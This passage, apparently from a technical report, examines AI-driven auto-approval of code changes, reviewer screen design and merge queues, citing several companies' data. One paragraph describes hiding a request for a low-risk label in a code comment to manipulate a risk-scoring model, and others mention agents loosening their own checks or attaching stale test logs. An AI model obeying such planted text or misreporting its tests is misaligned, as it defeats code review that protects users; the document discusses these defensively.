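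Another problem with the comparison is that the rates cover every change RADAR reviewed, including those it declined to merge. Some of those may never have merged, so they couldn't have caused an incident. In the extreme case, if all the reverts came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, the revert rate for those changes would be 54% of the rate for other changes, rather than a third.

Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes, and the overall revert and incident rates remained low. Before doing the same, another company would need to know the earlier approval rate and the incident rate for the newly admitted changes alone, but the paper gives neither.

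The 35% time saving is in elapsed time, which includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how much reviewing time was saved. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submission to close, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%.

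### How much reviewer time routing frees

Exempting quick changes from human review frees little reading time. The team in the earlier throughput example can check 36 changes a day at an average of 20 minutes each. If it automatically approves 20% of changes, and those would have taken only 5 minutes each, the average human time per incoming change falls by one minute (0.2 × 5), to 19, and capacity rises to about 38 changes a day. Capacity would rise to 45 (36/0.8) if the exempted changes took the average 20 minutes each.

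The wait can fall much more. If 35 changes arrive each day, the simple queue formula gives an average of one working day from submission to the end of review. With automatic approval, people still review 28 of the 35. These take 23.75 minutes each, so the team can review 30.3 a day, and the average time falls to 1/(30.3 − 28) days, or about three and a half working hours. The other seven changes are approved within minutes. The remaining reviews will probably be more tiring, though, because people no longer review the easy changes.

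### Routing at other companies

The web hosting company Vercel has published the most detailed account outside Meta. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a model that labels each change high or low risk. High-risk changes include those to authentication, payments, data integrity and infrastructure. Two fixed rules override the model and always send a change to a person if it touches 100 or more files or a protected part of the code. The model labelled 92% of security changes high risk and the other 8% low risk, though the fixed rules may have sent some of that 8% to a person.

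Before the trial, people had approved over half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that these reviews were just for show. Some surely were, but a careful reviewer may also have no comments on a sound change.

During the trial, 671 low-risk changes merged without review, and nobody reverted any of them. People reviewed the other 513 low-risk changes (43%), and two of those were later reverted. This is weak evidence about which is safer, because both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about one time in five even if skipping review made no difference. The split also wasn't random. Vercel's developers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and people are likely to ask for a review when they feel unsure.

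The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0 hours, and reviewers raised a security concern in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. Each reviewer's load had dropped from 13 changes a week to just over five, which may have given them time to look more closely. Even so, the only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

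Customer.io, which sells marketing software, had a different experience with risky changes. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that changes approved by the company's AI took a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the AI began approving them. High-risk changes that the AI passed to people took about a day. Such changes may always have taken longer than average, so this doesn't prove that routing slowed them down, but a team should track their waiting time separately.

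Stark (2026) reports in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that AI approval cut the median wait for a first approval at the software company Ona from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. A change qualifies for AI approval if it has fewer than 1,000 edited lines and avoids five sensitive areas, including database migrations and login code. Developers can't classify their own changes, and a person still merges each one. The number of merged changes more than tripled in four weeks, but developers also began submitting smaller changes, and Ona changed how it assigns reviewers at the same time. Stark gives no figures for reverts or defects, so the account is evidence only about speed.

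Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the company's changes merge without a human reviewer. It also reports that 0.53% of backend changes written by AI were reverted, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not by who reviewed it. Agents are involved in over 93% of Intercom's changes, so the few that people write themselves are probably unusual.

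Companies disagree about what counts as low risk. Under Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*, simple fixes to build jobs and release processes can merge after an AI review alone, while Ona requires a person to review every change to its build configuration. Both may be right, because one team might notice a build fault within minutes, while a fault in another team's build could expose its passwords. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) describes a stricter starting point, in which fixed rules approve a change only if they cover every edit in it. One rule allows edits to white space, so a change that also altered a price would still need human review. Danjou, whose company sells merge automation, rightly argues in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that a team that doesn't trust its tests enough to merge trivial changes automatically has a testing problem.

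### Rules that add review

Risk can also be a reason for more review. After outages, companies are tempted to require a senior engineer's approval for any change that AI helped write, and one firm in Chen and Stratton's interviews did so.

Reports in March 2026 said Amazon had such a rule. Four severe incidents had hit its retail website in a week, and one kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing internal documents seen by other news outlets, reported that an early draft had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that a senior manager planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported that there were about 335 of those systems.

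Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In its own statement, Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It is therefore unclear whether the company ever had a senior-approval rule. The evidence is firmer for a narrower measure in its cloud division, where Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after an earlier service interruption.

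If Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented the incident, because a person acted on the bad advice. Such a rule also does little to distinguish risky changes from safe ones once agents help with nearly every change, and it depends on authors admitting that they used AI.

Requiring a senior engineer's second approval for every AI-assisted change also takes a lot of review time. Suppose two of the six reviewers are senior, and each AI-assisted change needs 10 minutes from one of them in addition to the usual 20 minutes from another reviewer. If every change is AI-assisted, the team's capacity falls from 36 changes a day to 24. If only the riskiest 10% need the second approval, the average review time per change rises from 20 minutes to 21, and capacity falls to 34. The second rule uses senior engineers' time on the changes where it is most likely to matter,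 provided the risk score is reasonably good.

### How the sorting can fail

Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes from 2022 and early 2023, before coding agents were common, and warn that the models may perform worse without retraining. Some of the signals in the older formula, such as the author's experience with a file, are less informative when an agent wrote the code. Kurup and colleagues expect their measures to work on generated code because they describe the change rather than its author, but they didn't test this. A team can check this by calculating recall separately for generated and human-written changes.

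A percentile threshold can hide an overall rise in risk. If Meta recalculates its percentiles as new changes arrive, P50 always admits the half with the lowest risk scores, even if changes become more dangerous overall. If the number of harmful changes per 10,000 doubled from 20 to 40 and the score worked as well as before, that half would contain four or five harmful changes instead of two or three, but the approval rate would stay the same.

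Risky work can also be split into changes that each look harmless. An agent might first add a setting that lets checkout charge nothing for shipping when no price arrives, and leave it switched off. Vercel counts code behind a switched-off setting as low risk. A later one-line change then switches the setting on, and customers get free shipping whenever the price is missing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because size limits like those at Ona and Intercom give authors a reason to split their work. A team can guard against this by scoring all the changes from one request together, and by treating a change that switches on a setting as if it contained all the code the setting activates.

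An attacker could try to manipulate a model that assesses risk by hiding a request for a low-risk label in a code comment. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text before passing it to its model, gives the model no tools, and never automatically approves changes from unknown contributors. These measures should limit a successful attack to one bad merge, though that may be enough for the attacker.

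Pressure from a long queue is harder to prevent with technical measures. A manager can clear a backlog in an afternoon by loosening the threshold for automatic approval, and the damage will take months to show. At a rate of one harmful change in 2,170, there is a 63% chance of no incident in 1,000 automatic approvals. If the rate doubled, the chance would still be 40%. A month without incidents therefore can't justify a looser threshold. At Ona, the head of product design and engineering must approve changes to the criteria, and replacing the AI model counts as a change to the policy.

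Automatic approval also means that fewer people see the code. Adams and colleagues write that the time saved currently outweighs the loss of shared knowledge, but that this may change as RADAR covers more. They base this on a network analysis for which they give no figures. The loss is small when a tool deletes unused code, but larger if a new engineer never sees how colleagues handle ordinary changes to checkout. Partly for this reason, Vercel lets developers request a review of any change. A team could also discuss a few automatically approved changes each week.

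### Starting strict and widening

A team can introduce automatic approval in stages, starting while people still review everything.

1. Label changes silently. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting its model in this way before developers saw any labels. Run the classifier on every past change that caused an incident or a revert too, and find out why it would have let any of them through.

2. Write down what always needs a person, in terms that a machine can check. For the shop, this would include payments, prices, customer accounts, database migrations and access to secrets. It should also include the routing rules themselves and the settings of the tests and analysers, or an agent could loosen its own checks.

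3. Begin with fixed transformations that a person has approved, and with edits that can't affect the running program, such as corrections to documentation. A change should qualify only if every edit in it does.

4. Admit the safest 5% of other changes, with deferred review, a delay before merging and a small daily cap. For the shop, two or three a day would be enough. If the classifier fails or returns nothing, the change should go to a person.

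5. Send a random half of the eligible changes to human review before merging, and compare the two halves. This removes the selection problem in the figures from Meta and Vercel. It takes patience, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8% requires about 5,800 changes in each half. With 250 eligible changes a week, that is 46 weeks. A smaller team can compare the serious problems that people find when they read changes from both halves, which are probably more common than reverts.

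6. Set the conditions for stopping before the trial starts, and apply them to the automatically approved changes alone. Vercel would have stopped if reverts across all changes had tripled, from 1.7% to 5.1%. With 58% of changes unreviewed and the rest no worse than before, that would have taken a revert rate of about 6% among the unreviewed ones, or 16 times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes. Its separate limit of 1% for unreviewed changes was far more useful.

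7. Widen one thing at a time, such as the threshold for a single tool from 5% to 10%, and only after a minimum number of merged changes as well as a minimum number of days. Track the newly admitted changes separately, because the older and safer ones would otherwise hide their faults in the average.

8. Give the decision to someone who is not responsible for clearing the queue, and have them record the evidence for each step. Narrowing should need no such approval. If a tool causes an incident, the system should send its changes back to human reviewers at once and make it earn a clean record again.

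## Designing the reviewer's screen

When routine changes merge automatically, people are left to review the larger and less familiar ones. For each change, the reviewer has to work out what the developer wanted, what the agent did, where the code could be wrong, and what evidence there is that it works.

### What a list of edited files leaves out

GitHub and the review tool Gerrit list the edited files in alphabetical order and mark the added and removed lines. This works well for a change of a dozen lines. But if the agent's timeout change touches 20 files, the list might start with the basket page and a configuration file, show the new time limit in the shipping code two-thirds of the way down, and end with the tests. The reviewer can see every edited line but has to guess which edits belong together and why the agent made them. A renamed variable looks as important as a new price rule,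 and nothing on the page connects a line of code to the test that covers it.

Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that changes at the software company Salesforce regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest changes levelled off or even fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with those changes. Salesforce's review tool now groups edits by purpose, so new backend logic appears beside the matching edit to the user interface. It works out the groups from dependencies, shared files and similarity of meaning. The full analysis can take five minutes, so it starts when the author submits the change, before anyone opens it. Salesforce has published no comparison of reviews with and without the grouping.

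The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests which of the four questions have become harder. Of the respondents, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed. 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain a change, and 26% said less often. Written descriptions seem to have improved, though, since 47% said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before and only 20% said more often.

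In the survey, 26% of respondents named more context for reviewers about the author's intent as one of the two most helpful of 14 remedies. Only having authors review their own changes first ranked higher, at 27%. These percentages reflect respondents' opinions rather than measured effects. Newman and colleagues recommend making the intent or design central on the screen and keeping the code easy to get to, because reviewers still read the code to check what an AI reviewer has written.

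### How ARCTIC compares the request with the code

ARCTIC, which Maddila and colleagues at Meta described in July 2026, puts the intent first. It includes the AI reviewer Spotlight and works in four steps:

1. It infers the intent. A language model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title, summary and test plan, any plan the agent wrote, and linked tasks or documents. It doesn't see the code, because it might then infer the goal from whatever the agent happened to do. The intent is the reason for a change: a summary might mention a five-second timeout, while the intent is to stop the application hanging when another service fails to respond.

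2. It describes the code separately. A second model sees the edits without the description or the conversation, and lists in plain language what they do. Maddila and colleagues call this backtranslation.

3. It compares the two. A third prompt scores drift from 0 to 100, based on how many goals the code meets and whether it adds anything risky that nobody requested. Useful additions, such as a missing check for an empty value, don't raise the score.

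4. It ranks the regions to read. Spotlight shows its top few findings in order of severity, each with a reason.

Maddila and colleagues illustrate the screen with a fictional change that adds 892 lines of retry logic. To see how the parts work together, suppose this change belongs to the shop. The developer asked the agent to retry a failed shipping request up to twice, to wait longer before the second retry, and never to retry a payment. The agent did the first two but sent every outgoing request through the new code, including payments. With these invented details, the reviewer might see:

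| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | Retry shipping requests up to twice; wait longer the second time; never retry a payment |
| Drift | 60 out of 100, "significant": two goals met, one not met, and a risky addition |
| Regions to read | 1. The retry code around payments, which could charge a customer twice. 2. The condition that ends the loop |
| Milestones | The agent read the shipping code, wrote the retries, applied them to all requests and ran the tests |
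| Edited files | All 892 added lines, file by file |

A reviewer could find the payment fault in a minute or two, but the screen might not reveal a second problem. Each attempt can take two seconds, so three attempts can keep a customer waiting six seconds, plus the pauses between them. The developer never mentioned a limit on the total wait, so there is no unmet goal to raise the drift score. If Spotlight misses this problem too, the reviewer will find it only by reading the code with the customer's wait in mind.

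### What ARCTIC's results show

| What Meta tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred intent | 121 generated changes | 88% precision, 88% recall |
| Drift category | 118 changes | 64.4% exactly right |
| Highlighted regions | 208 changes with known problems | 10.8% precision, 9.7% recall |
| Showing authors the drift score | 193 pairs of versions | Drift fell by an extra 5.76 points |
| Self-review | Number not published | No attributed defects; 0.33% reverted, against 0.17% normally |

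The intent figures depend on a lenient test. Another model scored each inferred goal from 0 to 1 for its similarity to one a researcher had written, and any score above 0.5 counted as a match. In daily use, 101 of the 112 engineers who voted on an inferred intent approved of it, though engineers who didn't vote may have been less impressed or may not have read it.

The drift score is accurate at the extremes. Of the 21 changes it put in the best category, 20 belonged there, and it correctly identified 26 of the 31 worst changes. It placed only 16 of the 45 "moderate" and "significant" changes correctly, although most of its mistakes were off by just one category. The score can therefore flag a change that has gone badly wrong, but the difference between 45 and 55 isn't meaningful. The researchers also chose a sample with similar numbers of changes in every category, so the accuracy could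 be quite different in daily use, where one category may dominate.

The highlights are weaker, with recall below 10%, so a reviewer who reads only the highlights will miss most of what a colleague would have noticed.

Spotlight flagged 58% of the changes with known problems, more than twice as many as Meta's older AI reviewer. The overall scores imply that it also flagged about 38% of the 90 clean changes in the test, far more than the older reviewer did. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 changes had a problem, Spotlight would leave 42 of those and about 558 of the sound ones without a highlight. About 7% of the unflagged changes would have a problem, compared with 10% of all changes, so an empty highlights panel is weak evidence that a change is safe.

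The test with authors compared an earlier and a later version of each change. Drift fell an average of 11.82 points across all 193 pairs. Some of that fall is probably noise, because the study included only changes that first scored above 25, and scores picked for being high tend to come down when measured again. That doesn't explain why drift fell 5.76 points more among the 94 authors who saw their score, but those authors had chosen to use the new screen and may have been more careful to begin with. The statistical evidence for the difference is also borderline. The probability of one this large arising by luck alone was 2.6% in a test that counted only differences in the hoped-for direction, and 6.3% in a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values. A lower drift score also doesn't show that the code had fewer bugs.

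### Letting authors review their own changes

Meta also uses ARCTIC to let some authors act as the first reviewer of their own changes. If a change is eligible, the author works through the intent, drift and highlights and confirms that the code is correct. The change then either merges without a colleague's prior approval or goes to deferred review. By late spring 2026, 78 authors a week were completing this process. Authors completed it for 37% of eligible changes, and 76% of those merged by the faster route.

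Maddila and colleagues emphasise that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change, but people reverted these changes at almost twice the normal rate. Although not every revert is due to a defect, people may revert a faulty change without recording one, so the lack of attributed defects is less reassuring than it seems.

The difference is hard to judge without the number of changes. With 600 changes merged this way, 0.33% would mean two reverts where the normal rate predicts one, which could easily be chance. With 6,000, it would mean 20 instead of 10, which would be difficult to explain by chance. The comparison probably also favours self-review if ARCTIC selects safer changes for it. A team that copies the idea should publish both counts internally and compare similar changes.

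### Extra information takes time to read

An earlier trial at Meta shows that a feature meant to save code authors work can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes the requested edit. In the randomised trial, run in October and November 2024, some code changes got fixes written by GPT-4o and the others got none.

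Changes spent 5.5% longer in review when the fixes were shown. Reviewers also spent 6.7% more time looking at each change, according to the results table, though the text gives 5.5% for this too. Reviewers said they felt responsible for checking any code that appeared under their comments. Reviews took longer when the page showed more fixes, even if nobody accepted or rejected them.

In a second trial, Meta left the fixes visible to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who had to click to see one. Time in review was within 0.5% of the control group's, and none of the three time measures differed significantly. Authors still applied fixes for about 10.5% of the comments that called for an edit, almost the same as before, so showing the fixes to reviewers had taken up their time with no visible benefit.

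A slowdown of 6.7% adds 80 seconds to a 20-minute review. For the team with 720 reviewer minutes a day, it would lower capacity from 36 changes to fewer than 34. Every summary, score and highlight also adds reading time, so each has to save more time than it takes to read, or help reviewers find enough extra defects to justify the delay.

People can't easily predict this balance. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, designed a review screen with 17 practitioners, who considered misplaced trust the most dangerous problem with generated code. The screen has three levels: an overview of the change, an analysis of each file, and the code itself. It marks risk for files and single lines. Of 43 professionals surveyed, 63% expected the screen to reduce their overall effort. But they had only watched an animation of it and had not reviewed any code with it,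 and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. The design may be good, but a team should time some reviews with it before adopting it.

### Whether highlights make reviewers miss other faults

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems in small Python and Java programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review written by GPT-4, and a third from a complete list of the planted problems, which they believed was written by an AI.

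| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average review time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. If developers had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, so they added little of their own. The 71% estimate is too high if GPT-4 mostly found problems that developers would have noticed anyway. But developers with an AI review also commented on fewer places in the code, which suggests that they searched less widely.

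The complete list is the more relevant case now that AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4. Developers accepted nearly everything on it but saved no time, because they still checked each comment against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI reviews slow people down. It was also small, with 24 reviews per group, and the developers were reviewing complete, unfamiliar programs of 75 to 528 lines. Engineers who know the code and have used the tool for months may behave differently.

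Practitioners have the same worry. One developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* feared that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any other issue. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of those who answered said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents had useful remedies for most of the serious problems with AI reviewers, such as wrong or long-winded comments, but not for this one.

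Some kinds of help seem to improve code review. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 people reviewed code with and without a tool that traces what else an edit affects. With the tool, they worked quickly and found more bugs. In another experiment, with 85 participants, existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. Directing reviewers to a particular place in the code helps when the problem is there, and showing them how the code fits together may help them search for themselves.

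Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the reviewer has finished a manual one. AI comments can still go to the agent first, as long as any unsettled ones stay collapsed until the reviewer has finished. Few reviewers will read all of a 900-line change before they look at the highlights. Reviewers could at least read the request first and write down two or three things that might go wrong, such as a double payment or a long wait.

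### The order of files

File order also affects what reviewers notice. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people looked for two defects in different files, with the files' positions switched for half of them. One defect was equally easy to find in either position. The odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would find it when its file came first, only about 26% would find it when the file came last (odds of 0.36 to 1).

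It is less clear how much this matters in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 changes and found that the next change to a file was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. The correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.022, and it may reflect which files come late in the alphabet. The study also identified fixes by words such as "error" and "fail", which is a rough way to find missed defects.

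An earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues found that only 10% considered alphabetical order the best, and 66% wanted to group files by dependency or choose the order themselves. This doesn't prove that reviewers would find more defects with such an order, but it is easy to try. A sensible default is to start with the file where a mistake would do the most harm and keep each test next to the code it covers. The screen can also mark files that the reviewer hasn't opened. Some file always comes last, so two people reviewing the same change could start at opposite ends.

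### Splitting a large change

Reviewers also pay less attention to each file as changes grow. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file lowered the odds of any given file getting a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from 5 files to 20 would cut the odds by 74%. Some of those files probably needed no comment, but 47% of respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey said they had encountered overly large changes at least half the time.

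Stacked pull requests are one remedy. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, a stack is a series of small changes, each built on the one below it. Reviewers see only the edits in each layer, and different people can review different layers at the same time. Every layer must still meet the rules of the main codebase. GitHub began a private preview on 13 April 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), and opened it to the public in July.

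A map at the top of each change shows its place in the stack. The team can merge the whole stack at once or just the lower layers, and GitHub then moves the remaining layers onto the updated code, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026). Agents can create stacks too. Customers quoted by GitHub say reviews have become easier and faster, but the company gives no measurements.

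The shop's retry change might become three layers:

1. Tidy the shipping code without altering what it does.
2. Add the two-second limit and the flat rate.
3. Add the retries.

The first layer can be long and still quick to check, because replaying old orders should give the same prices. The reviewer can then spend most of the time on the other two layers. If the agent had mixed all three, hundreds of moved lines could hide a new price rule.

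Splitting has drawbacks too. The total number of lines stays the same, and an edit to the bottom layer may mean rechecking everything above it. Faults can also come from how layers interact. The reviewer of the third layer sees a loop with three attempts but not the two-second limit in another layer, so neither layer's reviewer can see the six-second wait. Someone should read the combined intent and test the finished stack as well as each layer.

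There is no well-supported ideal size for a code change. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 35% of files in ten-file changes had a bug fix as their next change, compared with more than 59% of files in very small and very large changes. The deep dip at ten files is hard to explain, and the rough method of finding defects makes it a poor basis for a rule. It is better to split a change wherever a reviewer could accept one part and reject another.

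### Summaries and attached evidence

An agent's description of its change can repeat a mistake the agent made. If the agent wrongly treats its connection limit as also covering the reply, it will write that checkout times out after two seconds. A summary generated from the code alone, like ARCTIC's, is more likely to show that the limit covers only the connection and that the reply has no limit. The screen should therefore show who or what wrote each summary and what it was based on.

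Few studies have tested whether summaries improve reviews. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for comparisons of reviews by people alone, AI alone and both together, to find out whether AI support directs people to important issues or encourages shallow reading. Until there are results, a short summary with an option to ask questions seems safer than a long one, because reviewers spend time on further explanation only when they need it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 79% of developers who had used AI for review used it to understand a change or guide their reading. Interviewees did so more often when the change was complex or the code was unfamiliar.

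Test results and recordings could replace some reading, but their effect is unmeasured too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists test logs, written reasons and records of where code came from among the kinds of evidence that researchers still need to evaluate. A bare "all tests passed" is of little use because the reviewer can't tell which goal each test supports. For the timeout change, the screen could match them up:

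| Goal | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout stops waiting after two seconds | A test in which the shipping program connects and goes silent; it fails on the old code and passes on the new | Whether two seconds suits real delays |
| The customer sees the flat rate | A ten-second recording of the checkout page during that test | Other browsers and baskets |
| Other prices stay the same | 10,000 replayed orders with identical prices | Kinds of order that nobody placed that day |

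The third column matters as much as the second because it shows the reviewer where to look. The team's own server should produce the evidence, since an agent could attach an old log or describe a test it never ran. Each item should be labeled with the version of the code it came from and disappear when someone edits that code. Recordings need to be short, because a reviewer has to watch one to learn anything from it.

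### Testing a new review screen

A team can try a new screen on old changes before using it for real decisions.

1. Write down which of the four questions each panel answers and what a reviewer would do differently after reading it. Remove any panel without a clear answer.

2. Collect past changes with defects that escaped review, and mix in some sound ones. Generate the summaries and highlights with the live system, and don't correct them by hand.

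3. Give these changes to reviewers who haven't seen them. Assign the old or new screen at random, so that people review every change on both screens but nobody reviews the same change twice.

4. Record the minutes spent and the defects found. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of defects found takes about 95 reviews of faulty changes on each screen, so a small team can expect to detect only large differences.

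5. Count highlighted and unhighlighted defects separately. Suppose reviewers find 40% of all defects on the old screen, and 70% of the highlighted ones but only 25% of the others on the new one. If the highlights cover half the defects, reviewers find 47.5% overall (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 25). If they cover a tenth, as Spotlight's roughly did, reviewers find 29.5%, and the highlights have made the review worse. The break-even point is one third.

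6. Include some wrong information, such as a summary that describes the connection limit as a limit on the whole request, or an empty highlights panel on a faulty change. Count how many reviewers notice.

7. Try each panel open, collapsed and missing. If reviewers find as many defects with it collapsed, leave it that way.

8. Afterwards, ask reviewers what the change does and which parts they didn't read. Don't rely on how confident they feel, since confidence barely differed between the groups in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, even when one group had the complete list of problems.

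9. Introduce the screen for a random half of reviewers instead of for volunteers. Compare their review minutes, reverts and escaped defects with the other half's, and repeat the test on old changes when the model behind the screen changes.

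## Merging approved changes and checking what got through

When review gets faster, approved changes can pile up waiting to be merged. Trunk, which makes developer tools, quotes Anthropic's Mike Krieger as saying that the growing number of changes overwhelmed the company's merge queue, the system that admits approved changes to the main codebase. Engineers had to redesign it completely.

Merging takes time because two changes can each pass their tests alone but fail together. Suppose one agent makes the shop's shipping function return prices in pence instead of pounds, and updates all the code that calls it. Meanwhile, another agent adds a gift page that calls the same function and expects pounds. Each change passes its tests because it is tested without the other, and the hosting tool reports no conflict because they edit different files. After both merge, the gift page charges £500 for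 a £5 delivery.

The risk grows quickly with the number of changes in progress, because 10 changes form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. In *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, Danjou (2026) analysed 153,000 merges by about 160 teams that use his company's merge queue. About one approved change in 130 would have broken the codebase where two to five engineers shared it, compared with one in eight where 40 or more did.

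### What CircleCI's figures show

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) is a common source for the claim that merging has become the bottleneck. Developers work on a change in a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, then merge it into the main branch. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests on both, and the report compares runs in September 2025 with runs a year earlier.

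| Teams, ranked by daily runs | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | +4.3% | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| Top 10% | +47.2% | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| Top 5% | +96.8% | +85.1% | +26.2% |

The widely quoted 59% is the rise in average daily runs across all projects and branches. It doesn't describe a typical team, because a few very busy teams pull up the average. The busiest made about 136,000 runs a day, while the median team made fewer than two.

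Runs on the main branch succeeded 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in over five years. In CircleCI's update for the second quarter of 2026, that rate recovered to 76.7%. The median team's feature-branch runs were up 7.7% from a year earlier, and its main-branch runs were flat.

These figures are consistent with a delay between writing code and merging it, but they don't measure one directly. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. A team that starts merging changes in groups could also trigger fewer main-branch runs while merging just as much code.

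### How a merge queue works

A merge queue tests each change against the code it will actually join. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the steps:

1. A developer adds an approved change, A, to the queue. The queue makes a temporary copy of the main branch with A included and starts the tests.
2. When change B joins, the queue makes a second copy containing the main branch, A and B. It tests this copy without waiting for A's result.
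3. If both copies pass, both changes merge.
4. If A's copy fails, the queue removes A, makes a new copy with only B added, and tests again.

If A is the shop's switch to pence and B is the gift page, A passes on its own, but A and B together fail if a test checks the price on the gift page. The queue then rejects B, and B's agent can correct the price before any customer sees it.

Testing several copies at once saves time but doesn't reduce the computing needed. If each change has a 95% chance of passing, there is a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one of the first nine changes fails, which wastes the first test of the tenth. Moving an urgent change to the front also restarts every test in progress, so a team should reserve this for emergencies.

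Uber's merge queue can prepare for failures by testing a change both with and without those ahead of it (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *CI at Scale*). The third change in line then has four possible starting points and the tenth has 512, so the queue uses a model to predict which tests it will need and runs only those. A small change can merge before a slow one ahead of it if it gets the same result with and without the slow one. After Uber improved the model's predictions, the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37% and the use of testing resources by 53%.

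### Testing changes in batches

A queue can also test a batch of changes in a single run. If each of ten changes passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole batch passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of the time, the queue has to find the faulty change.

The simplest search tests every change in the failed batch separately. For a batch of n changes that each pass with probability p, the average number of test runs per change is then

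1/n + 1 − pⁿ

The first term is each change's share of the batch run, and the rest is the chance that the batch fails and the change needs a run of its own.

| Batch size | Batch passes (p = 0.95) | Runs per change (p = 0.95) | Runs per change (p = 0.70) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.50 | 1.07 |

If the shop's tests take 20 minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can merge at most 24 changes in an eight-hour day, fewer than the 36 the shop's reviewers can check. Batches of five would raise the limit to about 56 (24/0.43). But if only 70% of changes pass, batching with this simple search saves nothing, so the team should first find out why so many approved changes fail.

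A faster search halves the list each time. The queue tests the main branch with the first five of the ten changes. If that passes, the fault appears somewhere in the last five, so the queue adds two or three of those and tests again. It takes three or four runs to find the first change that makes the tests fail. Adding changes in order also catches the pence problem. Testing each half separately would miss it if the two changes fell in different halves. At these rates, about a fifth of failed batches contain a second faulty change, so the remaining changes need another test afterwards.

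*Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby, 2023) cites earlier work finding that batching with this kind of search gives faster results overall when fewer than 40% of builds fail, and notes that the search needs to rerun only the tests that failed. In the paper's simulations with records from Ericsson and Chrome, testing all waiting changes as one batch kept feedback equally fast with up to 91% fewer machines.

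The search can also start with the changes most likely to have caused the failure. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) ranks changes by whether they edited code that the failing tests run. On 23 failed batches at the software company SAP, this ranking shortened the search in 18 cases and lengthened it in three.

Few teams use batches. Danjou found that 94% of merges in private codebases went through one at a time. GitHub's group-size setting controls how many changes merge together, but GitHub still tests each one separately. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) warns that risky changes can wait too long in a large batch, so a team could test those alone.

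### Releasing gradually and reverting

A merge queue catches only the bugs that its tests detect. Gradual release limits the damage from bugs the tests miss by giving the new version to a few customers first, as Amazon does with its one-box stage.

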